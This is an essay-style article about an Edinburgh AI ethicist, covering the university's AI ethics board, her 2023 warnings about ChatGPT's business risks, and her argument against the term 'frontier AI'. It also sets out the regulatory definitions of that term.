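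The university has a similar arrangement for AI it wants to use itself. A department that wants to buy AI software for a large administrative task will typically need approval from the ethics committee of its college or of the professional services, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Generative AI Guidance for Staff* (2024). If the software handles personal or confidential data, the department should also expect to assess its effects on equality and data protection. The board gives "guidance and advice", but in both cases a committee makes the decision, so the advice does not appear to be binding, though a committee that had asked for expert help would need a good reason to ignore it.

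The weakness of this system is that a school committee has to notice that a project raises a hard question about AI before it asks the board, and a committee with nobody who understands machine learning is the least likely to notice. The advantage is that the board doesn't have to look at every routine project that involves AI, and there must be many by now.

In April 2025 the University of Edinburgh advertised an internship for a PhD student to support the board and its review subcommittee for five hours a week. The intern would write short, clear summaries of ethical problems in research, drawing together the views of people from different subjects. According to the advert, the job was in the Centre for Technomoral Futures, so the centre seems to provide at least some of the board's staff.

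The board's best-documented work predates Helfrich's time there. In 2020 the UK government asked for comments on its National Data Strategy, and Vallor and the board drafted the ethical part of the university's response. Their main point, which Data-Driven Innovation's *University of Edinburgh highlights importance of ethics in National Data Strategy* also emphasised, was that data protection differs from the ethical use of data. For example, a university could store its students' records securely and lawfully and still use them to make unfair predictions about who will fail. Noteboom, the PhD student in education, later worked with the board on how universities should govern the data they collect about students' learning.

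The 2024 guidance for staff is by Michael Rovatsos, a professor, and Gavin McLachlan, a vice-principal, rather than the board. The board also does not seem to have published any of the cases it has advised on. Confidentiality is a likely reason, since researchers may not want to reveal a project before it starts. Without published cases, nobody outside the university can tell how often committees ask for the board's advice or whether they follow it.

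## Her arguments about ChatGPT and the term "frontier AI"

### The business risks of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and less than three months later Helfrich (2023) warned businesses to be careful with it. A version of her article first appeared in The Scotsman. The university reposted it on 23 February 2023, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute's copy is titled *Business risks of ChatGPT*. The article's first four points are about what ChatGPT gets wrong, and the last two are about how OpenAI made it and the energy it uses.

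Helfrich calls a large language model "a very large-scale predictive text machine", which is a fair description of how such a model writes. Given the words "The capital of Scotland is", it calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT further to hold a conversation.

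Helfrich concludes that ChatGPT isn't intelligent. She compares it to a parrot, which can speak our language without understanding it, and writes that people who feel they are talking to someone are making the same mistake as people who shout at a printer. She also argues that AI systems "do not grasp causality or logic". In her view, a language model doesn't know that 2 + 2 = 4, only that "4" usually comes next.

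But this doesn't follow from the training method alone, and the only way to find out whether it's true is to test the model. A model can complete "2 + 2 =" from memory, because that sum is all over the internet, but it will do much better on a sum it has never seen if training has given it some procedure for adding.

Helfrich ran one test. She told ChatGPT that if it is raining, then the streets are wet, and that the streets are wet, then asked whether it was raining. ChatGPT said yes. The right answer is "maybe", because a burst pipe could also have wet the streets. The first statement lets you infer wet streets from rain, or no rain from dry streets, but inferring rain from wet streets is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

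Rain is more likely when the streets are wet, though perhaps by less than people expect. Suppose it rains for 10 hours in every 100, and something else wets the streets in 9 of the 90 dry hours. The streets are then wet for 19 hours, and it is raining in 10 of them, just over half.

Helfrich says she gave ChatGPT the problem once, and it can answer differently on another try. People fall for this fallacy too. Her example was a good warning to anyone who trusted ChatGPT's confident tone in early 2023, but it is weak evidence for a claim about AI systems in general.

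It is now wrong about what the best systems can do. Models produce new mathematical proofs that a separate program checks line by line, rejecting any step that doesn't follow, however fluent it sounds. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar (2025) explains part of what changed. Older models used the same amount of computing on every word, whether "the" or the crucial "yes" in an argument, and they tended to continue from a mistake because each new word depended on the words before it. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write out more intermediate steps on hard problems. Such a model can list other causes of wet streets before it answers, and can go back if its first idea fails.

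Whether any of these systems understands what it writes, in the sense of being aware of it, is a separate question. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, still calls language models statistical tools for predicting text and insists that the software is unaware of what it is doing. Helfrich treats awareness and ability together, which made sense when ChatGPT seemed to lack both. A business deciding whether to use a model mostly needs to know what it can do.

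### Bias, invented sources, labour and energy

Her third point is that ChatGPT absorbs the internet's prejudices. When someone asked it to write code for assessing creditworthiness, it advised giving more credit to white applicants than to Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. Helfrich describes the remedy as a content filter that tells the system what not to write, and says such filters are far from perfect. Developers also change the model itself, using judgements of different answers made by people or other models. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a 2025 paper on these methods, identifies a weakness in the instructions Anthropic gave for comparing answers. The instructions were to choose the less harmful of the available answers, so if both versions of the credit code discriminated, the one that discriminated less would still be preferred.

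Lazar thinks discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than readers of the research on them might have feared. He gives much of the credit to researchers who found bias in photo labelling, search results and face recognition early enough for companies to improve them. It is hard to know what would have happened without those warnings, but if he is right, articles like Helfrich's are useful even when the worst harms they warn about don't happen.

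She also warned that ChatGPT cites journal articles that don't exist, and that a user can't tell without looking for them, whereas a search engine provides a link to check. Many chatbots now search the web and provide links too, which makes checking easier, but somebody still has to open the link and see whether the page supports the claim. *Moving Beyond the AI Hype*, published by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, mentions several lawyers who used tools such as ChatGPT and then cited fake cases in court, evidently without checking them.

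Helfrich's heading for this point is "It makes things up". That wording conflicts with Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, which argues that a system like ChatGPT cannot make up facts or make mistakes, because such words imply a mind. Helfrich was aware of the problem. After writing that the machine devours stereotypes "in its hungry mouth", she added that she was anthropomorphising. Still, "makes things up" is probably the clearest warning available for a newspaper reader.

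The fifth point comes from a Time magazine investigation. Workers in Kenya read descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide for nine hours a day so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Helfrich gives their pay as $2 an hour, the top of the range Time reported (about $1.32 to $2 after tax). Later writers treat such work as a continuing problem. *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, from 2025, describes the human labour behind AI as hidden, and *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of responsible AI from an African perspective, raises the question of whose labour and whose knowledge shape the technology. Better models have made the point about logic out of date, but not this one, because improving a model doesn't raise workers' pay.

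Helfrich was right to put "probably" in her heading about the environment, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much energy ChatGPT used. Her evidence was a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the computing costs "eye watering", but computing costs also cover chips and buildings. In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average query used about 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes, but he did not explain how he had calculated this. If his figure is right, a few queries hardly matter, but data centres' total electricity use has kept growing. Energy use is therefore a bigger concern for a company that runs AI agents all day than for an office that asks ChatGPT for the occasional email.

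### Resisting "AI for AI's sake"

Helfrich concludes from these six points that organisations should resist "the allure of AI for AI's sake". Taken literally, that conclusion needs hardly any of the six points, because nobody should buy a tool only because it is new, even one that works perfectly. Her opening advice, to handle ChatGPT with care "if at all", is stronger and depends much more on what the system could do in 2023. She also suggested that ChatGPT might not be "the Next Big Thing", but OpenAI had 400 million active users by early 2025, according to Lazar.

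The advice can still be useful. According to ISACA, the payments company Klarna replaced 700 employees with AI, then looked to rehire after customers complained about the chatbots. Klarna seems to have overlooked the sort of trade-off that Helfrich wanted organisations to discuss honestly, though one company's experience doesn't show that such replacements usually fail.

She presents all six points as risks to a firm's reputation or operations. Invented sources clearly are, but low pay in Kenya is a business risk only if customers, staff or regulators find out and care, and it would be just as wrong if they never did. The founders of recruitHER had a similar difficulty when they defended diversity by citing its effect on profits. Appealing to self-interest is a sensible way to get a manager's attention, but it leaves the ethical argument weaker than it needs to be.

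### Where "frontier AI" came from

In *The harms of terminology*, a seven-page paper in the journal AI and Ethics, Helfrich (2024) examines the words people use for AI. Its subtitle is "why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'", so she wants to drop the term altogether rather than define it better. The same issue included a paper on tackling AI hype and another on how people talk about existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

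The term was still fairly new in politics. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post, begins its history of the term in 1955, when an American military magazine used the adjective "frontier", meaning at the forefront of research, for guided missiles. In March 2018 China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train people for "frontier AI-related science issues". Several other early uses also came from or concerned China, and they were mostly neutral.

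In July 2023 the term became associated with danger. Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them from OpenAI, defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that might severely threaten public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

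Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible AI, complained before the summit that the government had let the industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined the term and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". The examples from 2018 only partly contradict his claim about OpenAI, because they use "frontier" as an ordinary adjective and not as a name for a class of dangerous models. People at OpenAI did help write the later definition. After the summit, AlgoSoc (2023) made a similar criticism, calling the event "safety washing" and objecting to the assumptions behind the "frontier model" agenda.

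The government used the term more broadly than these complaints suggest. A UK government paper on future risks said that frontier AI would bring today's risks on a larger scale, including fraud, disinformation and biased decisions. Bias was also one of Helfrich's objections to ChatGPT, so the term does not by definition exclude present harms. It could still draw attention away from them in practice, if ministers spend most of their time on something else. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judged that Britain had become a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety. However, Anderljung is not a neutral judge, since he helped to define the term.

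### The American frontier

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Nathan Sanders objected to the metaphor itself in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, a February 2024 Jacobin essay that also appeared on Schneier's blog. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner used westward expansion to explain American character and democracy. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick emphasised that white settlers had used the idea of a frontier to justify taking what they wanted from other people.

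Schneier and Sanders fear that AI will provide a similar excuse. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land, but were allowed to claim the minerals and even the water. They argue that AI companies now take copyrighted writing to train their models before any court has settled whether this is legal. Schneier and Sanders also mention OpenAI's Kenyan workers, as Helfrich had a year earlier.

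The comparison shows well how a boom can make some people rich while harming others. It is less convincing about the word "frontier" itself. Uber and Airbnb, two of the essay's other examples, had plenty of financial reasons to ignore local rules on taxis and hotels, regardless of what anyone called the internet. China's science minister presumably did not have the American West in mind when using the word in 2018.

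Schneier and Sanders use the phrase "modern frontier AI models" themselves. Their proposals include decent conditions for data workers and a publicly run alternative to corporate AI, but they don't propose that people stop saying "frontier". Helfrich is stricter about the word. She shares their target but not necessarily all their reasons, so their use of the history of the American West isn't evidence that her paper makes the same argument.

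A later philosophical paper, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), makes a more general argument about AI vocabulary, using "glosslighting" for misleading terms that increase confidence in AI while making it harder to hold anyone responsible. "Bias" is one example, because it can make discrimination sound like a technical glitch. The paper also argues that better communication is not enough, since powerful companies benefit from the confusion. If so, dropping the term "frontier AI" would be at best a small part of the remedy.

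### Responses to Helfrich's paper

Other researchers have cited Helfrich's paper but responded to it only briefly. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett notes in one sentence that the term "has also been criticized", cites her, and goes on using it. His continued use of the term is not surprising, since he helped write a definition of frontier AI in 2023, but he doesn't answer the criticism.

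Lazar comes closer to an answer. He defends "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems before they occur. One objection is that predicting powerful AI helps companies advertise it. Another is that it takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Lazar lists Helfrich's paper with four other works that make "related points" about hype, and refers to the same list for the second objection.

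Lazar replies that a conditional forecast, which describes what would follow if AI gained some ability, cannot plausibly add to hype. This seems too strong, because headlines often leave out the "if". He calls the complaint about distraction "wrong on every level". He argues that attention isn't a fixed quantity, that whether campaigning on one problem hurts or helps another is an empirical question, and that future harms might turn out to be worse than present ones.

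Most of this is persuasive about forecasting, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the term "frontier AI". A researcher could study future systems carefully and call them something else. Lazar also recommends *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), in which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply to what they call the Distraction Argument. They deliberately reconstruct the argument without attributing it to any particular critic, so the paper is not a reply to Helfrich specifically.

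These arguments also don't show what Helfrich thinks about the risk of extinction. Her ChatGPT article doesn't mention it, and a person could dislike the word "frontier" whether they thought that risk was serious or remote.

### Why the term has survived

The main argument for the term "frontier AI" is that some rules should apply only to the most capable models. A model that can help someone find flaws in a power station's software needs different safeguards from one that sorts holiday photos. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published the case for such rules, based on the chance that models trained with more computing power than any before them would have dangerous abilities. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compares six terms and finds "frontier AI" very helpful for the most advanced models at a given moment, though its author thinks policy should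 cover other AI too.

Definitions of "frontier AI" vary. Under Anderljung's definition, a frontier model must be potentially dangerous. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses the term for the most advanced models at a given time, so some models will always qualify, even if none of them is dangerous. Laws tend to use the amount of computing that went into training, because it is easier to measure.

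California's law, SB 53, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Its strictest rules apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A model above the computing threshold still legally counts as a frontier model after newer ones overtake it. A capable model can also fall below the threshold, for example through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's. Sexton accepts training computation as a workable measure for now but wants definitions to depend more on what models can do.

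Helfrich has not persuaded many people to give up the term. Besides these state laws, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition. OpenAI has a "Frontier Governance Framework", which *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares with other documents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has the term in its title, and *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial on health care by the bioethicists Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, also uses it. *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, a European University Institute article co-written by Helfrich's Edinburgh colleague Shannon Vallor, keeps the phrase in quotation marks.

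Still, the argument from regulation shows only that lawmakers need a category, and they could give it another name. The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI" instead of "frontier" and sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 operations in training. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that the choice of terms can affect both policy and how well a law works. The European wording is clumsier, but it names the risk the rules are meant to address, while "frontier" mainly means that a model is ahead of the others.
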